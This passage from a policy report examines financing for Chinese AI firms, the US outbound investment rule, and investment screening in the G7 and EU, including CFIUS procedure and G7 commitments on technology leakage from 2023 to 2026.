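Chinese AI companies can also raise money by listing their shares. In January 2026, the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong within eight days, raising a total of $2.4 billion. Once the shares trade, the exception for publicly traded securities lets an American fund buy them. The company gets no money directly from such a purchase. But investors in a private round pay more when they expect to find buyers later, so American demand for listed shares can still lower a Chinese start-up's cost of capital.

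The largest sums by far come from big technology companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. The big technology companies are publicly listed and have their own profits and access to loans, so the outbound rule was never likely to affect them much.

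### Whether money is what Chinese AI lacks

Chinese developers have used these funds to build the strongest open-weight models, and their best models trail the best American ones by only months. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, points out that they did this with a tenth of the funds available to American companies. If having less money were a decisive handicap, the gap in ability should be wider.

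That does not prove the rule has failed. The Chinese models might have been even better, or arrived sooner, with American money. Many of them also depend on spending, staff and chips from before 2025, and the effects of losing a good investor today may not show for years. Moreover, the rule's purpose is to avoid helping China's military, and a ranking of chatbots and coding models does not measure military use.

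Researchers also disagree about how short of money Chinese AI is. Wang argues that funding is not the main constraint and that the outbound rule will at most slow the industry slightly, though it still cuts off intangible benefits. State funds have invested heavily in so many similar companies that the problem is finding customers. Wang thinks governments that want to affect Chinese AI should limit its access to their own markets. By contrast, Logan Wright, a co-author of the Rhodium report, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Revenue from the AI laboratories of the 13 listed companies that Rhodium studied covers less than 8 per cent of this year's spending, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows.

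Wang and Wright disagree less than they seem to, because Wang is mainly concerned with start-ups and Wright with the cost of data centres and very large models. China has plenty of early-stage funding, but late-stage funding on the American scale is scarce. Anthropic alone has raised more than $80 billion, according to *New York Times* figures quoted in Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites a forecast that large American technology companies will make $791 billion of capital investments in 2026, against $118 billion for Chinese ones. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder said in November, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

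This is a problem for a policy that concentrates on venture capital. American venture investors mostly backed young companies, for which Chinese money is now easiest to find. The large companies that need far more are listed, so Americans may still buy their shares. The rule could make the most difference to private developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which need billions of dollars and cannot all get them from the state. American investors have that much to spend and have shown they will spend it on AI. The record of 2015 to 2021 may understate what the rule withholds from these companies, because no Chinese laboratory wanted such sums then. This argument assumes that American investors would offer the money if Washington allowed it and that Beijing would let the laboratories accept it. Neither assumption seems safe after the Manus case.

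### What a sound estimate would need

An estimate of the rule's effect has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. One common method follows two groups of companies over time. Suppose that Chinese AI companies with American backers raised an average of $50 million each before the rule and $30 million after it, while similar companies without American backers went from $40 million to $28 million. The first group lost $20 million and the second $12 million. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the rule cost each American-backed company $8 million. In general form:

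Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × A(i) × P(t) + e(i,t)

Here Y(i,t) is the outcome for company i in year t, a(i) is the company's lasting characteristics, and b(t) is whatever affects all companies that year, such as a slump. A(i) is 1 if the company had an American investor before the rule and 0 if not, P(t) is 1 once the rule applies, and e(i,t) is everything unexplained. β is the estimated effect of the rule, −$8 million in the example.

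The assumption that both groups of companies would otherwise have moved together is doubtful here. American investors chose companies that differed from the rest, and foreign participation was already falling before 2023. American chip controls and blacklists may also have affected the same companies at the same time. A researcher would need several years of data from before August 2023 to check whether the groups had been moving together. The researcher would also have to treat that month, rather than January 2025, as the likely start of the effect.

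Replacement money creates a less obvious error. Suppose that state funds respond to the rule by moving $3 million from each company without American backers to one that has lost them. The American-backed companies then end at $33 million each and the others at $25 million. Their losses are $17 million and $15 million, so the estimated effect is the difference, only $2 million. But one company from each group would together still have $8 million less than without the rule. To detect this error, the researcher would also need a comparison group that the replacement money does not affect, perhaps start-ups in a field that neither the rule nor Beijing's AI funds cover.

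The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of comparison. Funding is the easiest to measure, but the official rationale for restricting investment concerns management skill, networks and ultimately military capability. Better measures would include how quickly a company hires senior staff, whether it finds foreign customers, how its models perform for a given amount of compute, and whether it wins military contracts. The splits at Sequoia and GGV offer one way to test the effect, because they reduced American involvement in all of the firms' Chinese portfolio companies at once, regardless of how each company was doing. Researchers could compare those companies with others whose American investors stayed. This comparison would capture only part of what companies lose when American investors leave, because the Chinese partners who knew the founders best stayed on at the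 new firms.

The data would be hard to get. American venture firms told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese authorities had pressed them not to cooperate, and one said its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over basic information about its funds. GSR Ventures cited Chinese data rules when it declined to give exact amounts for a handful of companies. The Treasury's notifications include the value of each deal but not the companies that Americans turned down. In 2023, CSET recommended that Washington start with a pilot programme to collect data on American investment in China, and settle the aims of any screening before designing it. Congress has since required the Treasury to report each year on how the screening programme is working. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first report is due by June 2027 and will cover enforcement among other matters.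 The Treasury could also publish the number, size and type of notified deals, which would at least let researchers establish how much Americans still invest.

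## Investment screening across the G7 countries

Every G7 government can stop a Chinese company from buying one of its AI firms. At the start of 2026, only the United States also had a general programme to keep its own investors from funding AI firms in China.

### How CFIUS reviews a purchase

Suppose the Hangzhou start-up offers to buy the Texas company whose image analysis software it wants. CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Since FIRRMA, it can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions. The start-up would be buying the whole company, so CFIUS could review the deal even if the software is not critical technology.

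The type of software does affect whether the parties have to file. Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions are certain deals in which a foreign government has a large stake in the buyer, and deals for companies whose technology would need an export licence to go to the buyer. Most AI software needs no licence, but in January 2020 the Commerce Department began to require one for certain programs that train neural networks to analyse satellite imagery. If a similar control applied to the Texas company's product, the parties would have to file at least 30 days before closing. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

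A careful buyer may notify regulators of a deal even when the law does not require it, because clearance normally protects the deal from later review. CFIUS can investigate an unreported deal years after it closes.

The parties can submit a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. Declarations suit simple cases, unlike a Chinese purchase of satellite imaging software. For a notice, lawyers usually send a draft, answer the staff's questions and pay a fee of up to $300,000, depending on the deal's value. A 45-day review begins when the committee accepts the notice. American intelligence agencies assess the buyer's intentions and capabilities. The committee's member departments then consider what the buyer could do with the target company and how badly that would harm national security. The start-up's hopes of selling to the Chinese armed forces would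 weigh heavily against it.

If the committee still has concerns after 45 days, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It can also negotiate a binding agreement that sets conditions on the deal. A foreign owner might have to keep source code on American servers, leave security decisions to American citizens approved by the government, and pay for an outside monitor. Such conditions can work when the buyer mainly wants revenue, but they would do little in the Texas case, because the start-up wants the software itself.

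When the committee tells companies that it will recommend a block, most withdraw. If they don't, the case goes to the president, who has 15 days to decide. A case that uses every stage takes 120 days, though parties that run out of time often withdraw and file again. To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and conclude that other laws are inadequate. Courts cannot review those findings, but in *Ralls* (2014) a federal appeals court held that a company must be able to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond.

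In September 2017 President Trump blocked the $1.3 billion sale of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chip designer, to Canyon Bridge, a fund backed by Chinese state money. The parties had filed for review three times. The White House cited the possible transfer of intellectual property and the Chinese government's role in the deal. Trump also acted against a much smaller deal in January 2026, when he ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up chip-making assets it had bought from Emcore in 2024 for about $2.9 million.

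CFIUS also reviews investments from friendlier countries. Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips, had to delay its stock market listing while CFIUS examined an investment by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The parties changed G42's stake to non-voting shares, which limited its influence over Cerebras, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. G42 was also one of Cerebras's largest customers and could still buy its products under export licences.

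CFIUS received 209 notices and 116 declarations in 2024, nearly six times the annual rate of reports under the outbound rule.

### Britain, Japan and Canada

The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lists AI among 17 sensitive areas of the economy. A buyer must get approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in one of them. The AI category covers companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A company that develops a chatbot for travel agents would normally be outside it. The Act applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones, and a deal completed without required approval is void.

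The government has 30 working days to clear a deal or "call it in" for a full assessment, which can take another 75 working days, or longer if the parties agree. It can also call in deals outside the 17 areas and stakes below 25 per cent that give the buyer material influence over a company. The government received more than 1,100 filings in the year to March 2025 and issued fewer than 20 final orders.

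In Britain's best-known chip case, Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, bought Newport Wafer Fab in Wales in 2021, before the National Security and Investment Act took effect. In November 2022, ministers used the Act's power over earlier deals to order Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the plant, which the American company Vishay later bought. The Act also covers purchases and licences of assets such as patents and designs. In July 2022, the government used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. It thus used an investment law to block a technology transfer that involved no company purchase and that one might expect export controls to cover.

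Japan has much lower thresholds. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a foreign investor must notify the government before buying 1 per cent of a listed company in a designated business, or even one share of an unlisted company. Most AI developers are classed under software and information processing, which are designated businesses. Investors can avoid prior notification if they stay off the board and away from sensitive technology, but the exemption is narrower in the most sensitive businesses and closed to most state-owned investors. The government normally has 30 days to examine a notification and can extend this to five months. It may then recommend changes and, if the investor refuses, order them.

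Japanese officials rarely make their objections public. Their best-known formal refusal came in 2008, when they stopped a British fund from increasing its stake in the power company J-Power. An investor that expects trouble will usually change or drop a deal before an order is needed, so the lack of a famous AI case is weak evidence of how strict Japan is. The coalition that took office in October 2025 agreed to set up a Japanese counterpart to CFIUS, which would bring more departments into the reviews.

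The Investment Canada Act lets the Canadian government review foreign investments of any size, including minority stakes and new businesses, on national security grounds. The government's guidelines list AI among the sensitive technologies that may lead to a review, which can last 200 days or more. Amendments passed in 2024 require investors to file before closing deals in sectors named by regulation and let ministers impose conditions during a review.

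In June 2025 Canada ordered the closure of the local subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras and image analysis software. The government cited national security but published little of its reasoning. Hikvision had built its Canadian business from scratch, so the case shows the value of a law that, unlike the CFIUS rules, also covers greenfield projects.

### The European Union's common minimum

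France, Germany and Italy screen foreign investment under national laws that treat AI differently. France includes AI in its list of critical technologies. Germany's list is more specific and includes AI that can carry out cyberattacks, imitate people to spread disinformation, or identify people for surveillance. Italy can set conditions on what happens to a company's technology after a foreign investment. In 2022 it let the Chinese robot maker Efort increase its stake in Robox, an Italian robotics company, but vetoed a licence for Robox's technology.

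The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require all 27 member states to screen purchases in a common set of sensitive areas. Negotiators reached political agreement in December 2025 and the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*. Most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. Until then, national laws continue under a 2019 regulation that lets governments exchange information but does not require them to screen purchases. Cyprus began screening in April 2026, so all 27 member states now do it, according to *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关* (高, 2026).

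Under the new regulation, a foreign investor will need approval before it gains effective participation in the management or control of a company in one of the sensitive areas. The regulation sets no percentage threshold, so a modest stake may be enough if a supply contract or several board seats let the investor influence what the company does. The regulation does not cover purely financial holdings.

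The regulation's annex takes two AI categories from the EU's AI Act. The first covers developers of general-purpose models, and of systems based on them, that are "suitable for the development of space or defence application". The second covers developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and of any systems based on those models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The current American outbound rule uses the same threshold to ban investment in a developer.

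The European Union has added a compute threshold to its inbound investment rules, while the US Treasury is proposing to remove one from its outbound rules. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk.

Because the common minimum covers systems "based on" a model with systemic risk, a company in Lyon that builds a customer service assistant on another firm's largest model seems to need approval for a foreign takeover. A company in Turin that trains its own small face recognition model may fall outside the minimum because the model is not general-purpose, unless the product is on the EU's export control list, even though a foreign army would probably find the Turin company more useful. Member states may screen more than the minimum, and could fill this gap with a category like Germany's for surveillance.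 The "based on" wording would, however, make it easier to cover a company like the maker of Manus, which could argue under American rules that it only built on other companies' models.

From 2028 the EU regulation will require every member state to screen purchases by foreign-controlled subsidiaries inside the EU, as well as direct purchases from outside it. In November 2022 Germany blocked the sale of Elmos's chip plant in Dortmund to Silex, a Swedish company with a Chinese owner. A government that examined only direct purchases from outside the EU might have missed that sale.

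The EU's minimum rules do not require approval for greenfield investments, so a Chinese company could open an AI laboratory in Paris and hire local researchers without needing permission under those rules. Governments may still choose to screen such projects, and 高 reports that Germany and the Netherlands are tightening their national checks on data centre investments.

The country where the target company is based makes the final decision. Other governments may comment, and the Commission may issue an opinion, for example if it thinks a purchase would harm security in several countries. The deciding government must give these views "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it can still approve the deal over their objections. If France regarded the sale of an Italian AI company as dangerous, it could present its evidence and ask for a meeting, but it could not block the sale.

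National authorities reviewed 3,136 transactions in 2024, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, though many were Swedish filings that turned out to be harmless or outside the law's scope. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU FDI State of the Union 2025* found that about 85 per cent of cases ended in unconditional clearance and 5 per cent in a prohibition or an abandoned deal. The Commission issued opinions on less than 2 per cent of the cases governments shared with one another.

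These figures contain little information about AI. In 2024 semiconductors made up 21 per cent of the critical technology cases that went to an in-depth review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released fifth annual report on screening of foreign direct investments*, while AI and quantum technology were counted in a residual category that made up 26 per cent. The European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025) describes transparency on individual transactions as "neither possible nor appropriate". Without details of individual transactions, outsiders can see how often governments intervene but can seldom judge whether they chose the right cases.

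G7 countries can treat the same small investment very differently. Suppose a Chinese company wants 8 per cent of an unlisted AI developer and a seat on its board. In Japan it would have to notify the government first. In Britain it would not have to, but ministers could call in the deal if the seat and the stake together gave it material influence. Canada could review the investment under its general national security power. In the United States the board seat would give CFIUS jurisdiction only if the developer had critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. Under the new EU regulation, screening would depend on how much influence the Chinese company gained in practice.

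### The EU's review of investment going out

On the same day in January 2024, the Commission proposed the new inbound regulation and published a white paper on outbound investment. The inbound proposal became law in less than two and a half years, while the EU has so far only collected information on outbound investment.

The white paper said that governments knew too little about their investors' activities abroad, and suggested that they monitor investments and assess the risks before anyone decided on a law. The Commission then held a public consultation and published the results in July 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission urges member states to review outbound investments*. Companies were uneasy, and members of the lobby group BusinessEurope pressed Trade Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis about possible controls that month, according to Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis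 advocates targeted approach to economic security*. Dombrovskis promised that any measure would be "targeted", and no decision was due before autumn 2025.

The EU's Recommendation 2025/63 followed on 15 January 2025, less than two weeks after the American outbound rule took effect. It asks member states to review their investors' deals in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to 1 January 2021. The review covers acquisitions, joint ventures, new facilities, venture capital and transfers of assets such as intellectual property. The recommendation does not ban any transactions or require investors to report them. Noerr's *Strengthening the EU's economic security* stresses that it does not bind member states.

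The review covers investments in every country outside the EU, including a German company's purchase of an AI start-up in California or a French fund's stake in one in Shenzhen. The broad scope avoids singling out China and may reveal unexpected risks, such as a company in a friendly country that passes technology on. But it also gives officials many harmless deals to examine. Investors don't have to report their deals, so officials must rely on company reports, commercial databases and whatever investors volunteer.

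Member states were to report their progress by 15 July 2025 and their full findings by 30 June 2026, though the European Commission's press release had given 31 March 2026 for the second report. The European Policy Centre's *Sharpening Europe's economic security tools* describes the purpose as giving the Commission more data on whether it needed an outbound instrument. According to Dechert, governments submitted interim reports in July 2025, but it calls progress towards an EU mechanism "gradual".

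The Commission's own plans changed little in the meantime. The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), published that December, lists the recommendation among the EU's existing security tools, but its many new measures do not include outbound screening. Several of them concern inbound investment. The Commission wants to identify start-ups in critical technologies that are vulnerable to hostile foreign takeovers and help them find European investors instead. It may also support companies that run short of money because a government blocked their foreign investor. This is a real drawback of inbound screening, since a young AI company whose only willing buyer is Chinese may fail if the sale is blocked.

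In one respect, Europe's aims are now the opposite of America's. The European Commission wants conditions on foreign investment that encourage technology transfer into Europe, especially in industries such as electric vehicles, where Chinese companies lead. On 26 June 2026, four days before the full outbound reports were due, the EU published the *Joint statement by the European Parliament and the Commission* (2026). It announces a plan for conditions on inbound investment in strategic sectors and does not mention outbound investment.

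The member states send their full reports to the Commission and to one another, so the public will learn about the contents mainly from what those governments release. According to Dechert, the Commission will use the reports to assess whether a policy response is needed and what it might contain. Any legislation would take years to apply. The inbound regulation will apply four years after the Commission proposed it, and on that timetable an outbound law proposed in January 2027 would apply in January 2031.

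### Britain, Japan and Canada on investment going out

None of the three had general outbound screening for AI when 2026 began, although their existing laws differ in what they can reach.

Britain said in the Atlantic Declaration, a joint statement with the United States in June 2023, that it would consider how outbound measures could work and consult business about them. Its National Security and Investment Act already covers some outgoing deals, because it applies to assets and companies abroad that have a sufficient connection with the UK. If a British chip designer put its patents into a joint venture in Shenzhen, ministers could probably call in the transfer. But they could not review a London venture fund's $30 million investment in the Hangzhou start-up, the kind of deal the American programme was meant for, if the start-up had no business in Britain and acquired no British assets.

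Japan has the oldest outbound procedure of the three. Its foreign exchange law requires investors to notify the government before they make direct investments in a few kinds of foreign business, including arms manufacturing but not AI. The government has paid more attention to know-how instead of extending this list. Since the end of 2024, Japanese companies have had to report before transferring certain manufacturing technologies abroad, including those for making photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in chip production. Such a requirement could apply to a company that builds a factory in China and teaches local staff to run it, but it would not apply to a fund that supplies only money and contacts.

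The Investment Canada Act covers only investment in Canada. Canadian sanctions can block dealings with particular foreign companies, but they do not amount to a review of investment in Chinese AI. Some large Canadian investors have pulled back voluntarily. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan paused new direct investments in private Chinese companies in early 2023. A pension fund can reverse such a decision without asking or telling the government.

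### Why outbound screening is rarer

The table compares the main powers. The entries on outbound investment describe the position at the beginning of 2026 for Britain, Japan and Canada.

| Government | Foreign purchase of a domestic AI firm | Domestic investment in a foreign AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CFIUS can clear a deal or impose conditions; the president can block it | Notification or prohibition for Chinese AI, depending mainly on use and compute |
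| United Kingdom | Mandatory approval above 25 per cent in listed areas of AI; wider power to call in deals | No general screening; some power over deals that involve British assets or business |
| Japan | Prior notification, from 1 per cent of a listed company or one share of an unlisted one | Prior notification in a few businesses, not including AI |
| Canada | National security review of investments of any size, including new businesses | No general screening |
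| France, Germany, Italy | National approval; EU minimum for certain AI from January 2028 | No general screening; asked to review past and current deals |
| EU institutions | Commission can give an opinion but cannot block | Commission can recommend and propose a law; no power over individual deals |

Part of the difference is legal. The EU has power over common trade policy, including foreign direct investment, but each member state is responsible for its own national security. EU treaties also protect the movement of capital to and from non-EU countries. To stop a German investor from buying into a Chinese AI company, a government would have to show that the restriction served public security and was proportionate. The EU applies the same kind of test to inbound restrictions, requiring a "genuine and sufficiently serious" threat. Such a threat is easier to show when a foreign state gains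 control of a domestic company than when a domestic fund buys 5 per cent of a foreign one.

The national governments of Britain, Japan and Canada control both security and investment policy, so divided powers cannot explain why they have held back from restricting outbound investment. Their leaders may lack emergency powers like those Biden used, but a British government with a parliamentary majority could pass an outbound investment law, so the main obstacles there are probably not legal.

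Missing information is a problem for all of them. A foreign takeover leaves records in the country where the target is based, and the target's managers, shareholders and competitors can tell the government about it. An investment in an unlisted start-up abroad may leave only a record of payment and a contract. National investment statistics usually record the value and broad industry of large stakes, which is not enough to distinguish a developer of military image recognition from a maker of office software. European governments had less information than the private deal counts available in Washington provided, and the recommendation was an attempt to catch up.

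Governments want evidence of harmful deals before they require investors to report, but without that requirement they may never find those deals. Requiring investors to report deals, without prohibiting any, could reduce this problem with only a modest burden, though some investors would probably fail to file, as Amidi did.

Exposure to China also makes governments cautious. European and Japanese companies have factories and joint ventures there, and some need Chinese technology to compete in the Chinese market. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and trade risks, gives the example of Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. Cariad owns shares in a Chinese developer of self-driving technology that Beijing regards as important to its independence in AI and chips. In 2022, Volkswagen announced plans to spend about €2.4 billion on a partnership with Horizon Robotics, which makes chips and software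 for automated driving.

A rule that stopped such investments would harm a carmaker much more than the American rule harms a venture fund, which can put its money into another start-up. Volkswagen needs driver assistance systems that suit Chinese roads and customers, and a Chinese partner can supply them. Volkswagen may also receive as much technology as it provides. Governments would have to weigh that gain against the help that Volkswagen's money and engineering give to its partner. They avoid most of this difficulty with inbound screening, since it usually restricts a foreign buyer and the domestic company can look for another one.

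The European Commission says the EU must be ready "to accept economic costs" in return for greater security, but it has not yet asked European investors in Chinese AI to bear such costs.

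## What the G7 has agreed on technology leakage, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the United States got the other G7 members to agree that controls on outbound investment might be useful. The leaders repeated this in 2024, but their main economic statement of June 2026 leaves it out and refers only to "technology leakage". This is the G7 and EU term for technology transfer that a government regards as a security risk. The same month, the US government barred foreigners, including citizens of its six G7 partners, from using two of the most advanced American AI models.

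### How the members agree on a sentence

The leaders' sherpas exchange drafts of a G7 text before the summit, and the members do not vote on it. Suppose American officials propose the words "we will restrict investment in sensitive technologies abroad" and the Japanese sherpa cannot accept them. The presiding government can drop the sentence or look for a weaker one all members will accept, such as a promise to consider restrictions. The published wording therefore shows roughly how far the least willing member would go, but seldom which member that was, because governments do not normally publish the drafts.

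The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which archives and assesses the summits, calls the resulting commitments "politically obligatory", though each government carries them out under its own law.

According to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit*, a communiqué needs every member's agreement, while a chair's summary does not. The G7 Research Group (2025) maintains that all the members also discussed and agreed to the chair's summary of the 2025 summit. Even so, a joint statement is safer evidence of what all seven governments accepted.

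### What the hedges at Hiroshima conceded

In their 2023 statement on economic security, the G7 leaders agreed, with heavy qualifications, to share information about the risk that their technology would strengthen threatening militaries, and to take further action on exports and investment. They added, also with heavy qualifications, that measures against the risks of outbound investment "could be important".

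| Wording | What it left open | Who probably wanted or gained from it |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound measures "could be important" | Whether anyone needs such a measure | All the governments that had no general outbound screening for AI, which then included the United States |
| Further action "where necessary", "corresponding to the circumstances of each country" | Whether and how each member acts | Members with large business interests in China, such as Japan and Germany |
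| Members will seek to align their approaches "where feasible" | Whether national rules have to match | Reluctant members, but also Washington, which could write its own rule without waiting for the others |
| A "narrow set" of technologies, without undue effects on wider trade | Which technologies are sensitive | European governments and companies that feared a broad break with China |
| China not named anywhere in the statement | Whether the measures are aimed at China | Governments trying to stay on good terms with Beijing |

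The last column is partly inference, but some evidence exists for Japan, which held the presidency that year. Brunswick Group's *G7 2023* (2023), a briefing by an advisory firm, reports that Japan opposed "some outbound capital rules" because it wanted to keep engaging with Beijing on economic matters. Brunswick does not say which rules Japan opposed or how the firm learned of it. The account is plausible, since many Japanese companies have factories in China, but it comes from one source. Brunswick also places Japan with the United States among the members that took a harder line on China, so Japan probably objected to outbound capital rules in particular.

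The firm also describes a wider bargain, in which European governments accepted language on limiting transfers of advanced technology to China, and in return the leaders clearly rejected "decoupling", a general cutting of economic ties. France and Germany still opposed the tougher American and Japanese positions. Most members also worried that American export control proposals would make the group look hostile to Beijing.

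Washington gained agreement with its reasoning. The leaders declared a common interest in keeping certain military technologies "from being fueled by our companies' capital, expertise, and knowledge". President Biden based his executive order three months later on a similar argument about intangible benefits. A government that wanted a rule on outbound investment could now tell its parliament that all seven leaders had recognised the problem, although none had promised to act on it.

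American officials described the result in stronger terms than the text supports. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, listed outbound investment measures among the group's tools for protecting sensitive technology, according to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA. Export Compliance Daily's *G-7 Summit Ends With Alignment on Outbound Investment Screening, Export Controls* (2023) quotes another senior official, who called the agreement to explore the subject "a significant muscle moment". The official said the countries had agreed to monitor investments that could help China's military, but the economic security statement contains no such promise.

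The same official said that countries, including the United States, would have to "decide for themselves" what to do. A few days earlier, a Treasury official had described the planned American mechanism as still "quite debated and deliberated" within the administration. The hedged wording therefore suited the United States almost as well as Japan in May 2023.

China still complained. VOA reports that its Foreign Ministry urged the G7 not to become "an accomplice in economic coercion", by which it meant American sanctions and efforts to disrupt supply chains.

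### The wording from Apulia to Evian

G7 leaders promised at Hiroshima to make "year-on-year progress" on economic security. Italy held the next presidency, and the United States and Italy disagreed before the summit about how much attention the subject should get, according to *The Apulia G7 Summit* (Bosticco, 2024).

At Apulia in June 2024, the G7 leaders listed seven steps on economic security, including one on outbound investment. By then Biden had signed his order and the European Commission had published its white paper, but the sentence on outbound investment had hardly changed since Hiroshima. The leaders now said they "believe", rather than "recognize", that outbound measures could be important, and they called the group's goals "common and urgent". But the economic security chapter no longer included the promise to seek to align national approaches. The leaders were firmer about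 inbound screening and promised to "work to ensure the effectiveness" of their national systems.

Bosticco nevertheless counted outbound investment among the subjects on which the leaders had committed to closer collaboration, which is a generous reading. Bosticco also warned that future governments could easily undo other Apulia promises, such as those on partnerships with poorer countries and money for Ukraine, but the sentence on outbound investment contained no commitment to undo.

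Ministers' statements show whether the G7 keeps raising a subject between summits. In the economic security paragraph of their May 2024 communiqué from Stresa, G7 (2024), the finance ministers wrote of "safeguarding critical and emerging technologies" but did not mention outbound investment. The trade ministers mentioned it that July in a statement, G7 (2024), that repeats the Apulia sentence almost word for word.

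Technology leakage became less prominent on the G7's agenda in 2025. When finance ministers met at Banff in May, the economic security section of their communiqué, G7 (2025), dealt with unfair subsidies and similar practices, supply chains, and the large number of cheap parcels from online shops. The leaders issued no joint communiqué at Kananaskis in June. The G7 Research Group's *2025 Kananaskis Summit* (2025) lists their documents, which include statements on AI, quantum technology, critical minerals and wildfires, but none devoted to investment or to economic security as a whole. In the G7's *Kananaskis Common Vision for the Future of Quantum Technologies* (2025), however, the leaders recognised that quantum technology could enable new defence capabilities. Late that year, finance ministers were again discussing minerals, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Finance Ministers call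 for responsible production and supply of critical minerals* (2025).

In February 2026, a group of think tanks that advises the G7 tried to revive the wider subject by recommending, in ECFR's *Boosting economic security collaboration* (2026), that the G7 set common standards for investment screening and export control. The governments did not take this up in their main economic texts that spring. Trade ministers met in Paris in May and promised in their communiqué, G7 (2026), to "deepen exchanges" in order to identify weak points in strategic sectors, including critical technologies. One aim was "addressing the risk of technology leakage". The leaders repeated this sentence six weeks later at Evian, in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

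| Text | On outbound investment | On protecting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, Hiroshima, May 2023 | Measures "could be important"; members will seek to align where feasible | Preventing leakage to threatening militaries, through action on exports and investment |
| Leaders, Apulia, June 2024 | Measures "could be important"; no promise to align | Export control, inbound screening and research security |
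| Trade ministers, July 2024 | Same as Apulia | Export control and inbound screening |
| Finance ministers, May 2025 | Not in the economic security section | Not in the economic security section |
| Trade ministers, May 2026 | None | Exchanges to address "technology leakage"; talks on forced technology transfer |
| Finance ministers, May 2026 | Not in the economic security section, which covers minerals and e-commerce | Restricting Russia's access to critical technologies |
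| Leaders, Evian, June 2026 | None | Exchanges to address "technology leakage" |

The G7 had already used the word "leakage" at Hiroshima in 2023, in the heading of the passage that covered outbound investment, so a government could still argue that the 2026 Evian sentence covers such investment too. But the leaders did not define the term at Evian, and it could equally refer to a stolen file, an engineer who changes jobs or a joint venture that hands over its designs. They promised only to continue their exchanges, which a government can do by sending an official to a meeting.

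The G7 can be much more specific when its members want to be. The trade ministers listed possible tools for securing critical minerals in the same communiqué that mentioned leakage, including price floors, quotas, joint purchasing and subsidies to cover price gaps, though they promised only to keep discussing them. The leaders also created a platform on economic coercion in 2023 and a contact group on semiconductors in 2024, but no such body for outbound investment.

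The texts do not explain why the outbound sentence disappeared. The United States had less use for a joint statement once its own rule was in force. Minerals had become a more urgent shared problem, and the trade ministers expressed "grave concerns" about arbitrary export restrictions on them. The members' wider disputes with the Trump administration also made any broad text harder to negotiate. Officials may still discuss outbound investment in private, but the group's main statements on trade and economic security have not included it since 2024.

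Other ministers have stressed openness. Digital ministers meeting in Paris in 2026 linked open AI with growth and research collaboration, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

### Why the members score 100 per cent

The G7 Research Group scores how well members keep their promises, and politicians pay attention to the results. In 2015 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, publicly cited the group's compliance figure of about 80 per cent.

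The G7 Research Group's *Final Compliance Report on the 2023 Hiroshima Summit* covers only 20 of 653 commitments, or about 3 per cent. The group's *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) shows that one of the 20 came from the economic security statement, but it concerned partnerships to strengthen supply chains. The sentence on outbound investment would have been hard to score, because the wording "could be important" does not commit governments to any action.

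For Apulia, the researchers chose a sentence that comes closer to the subject. The leaders had written that they were building resilient economies and supply chains, improving their tools against harmful practices, and "safeguarding critical and emerging technology" that could threaten international security. Each member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The published percentage converts the average score to a scale from 0 to 100:

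compliance = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2025) gave +1 to seven of the eight members, counting the EU, and 0 to Japan. The average was 0.875, which converts to about 94 per cent. By the final report in June 2025, Japan had also reached +1, which raised the result to 100 per cent. The scale makes partial efforts look respectable, because a group in which every member scored 0 would still get 50 per cent.

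Under the criteria in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025), a member needs "strong action" on all three parts of the sentence to earn full marks, but many actions qualify. Safeguarding technology can mean funding a patent office, tightening research security, changing export controls or supporting investment screening. Most of these actions can also count towards resilient supply chains. A government could therefore earn full marks without considering outbound investment. Britain, Japan and Canada all earned full marks without general outbound screening for AI.

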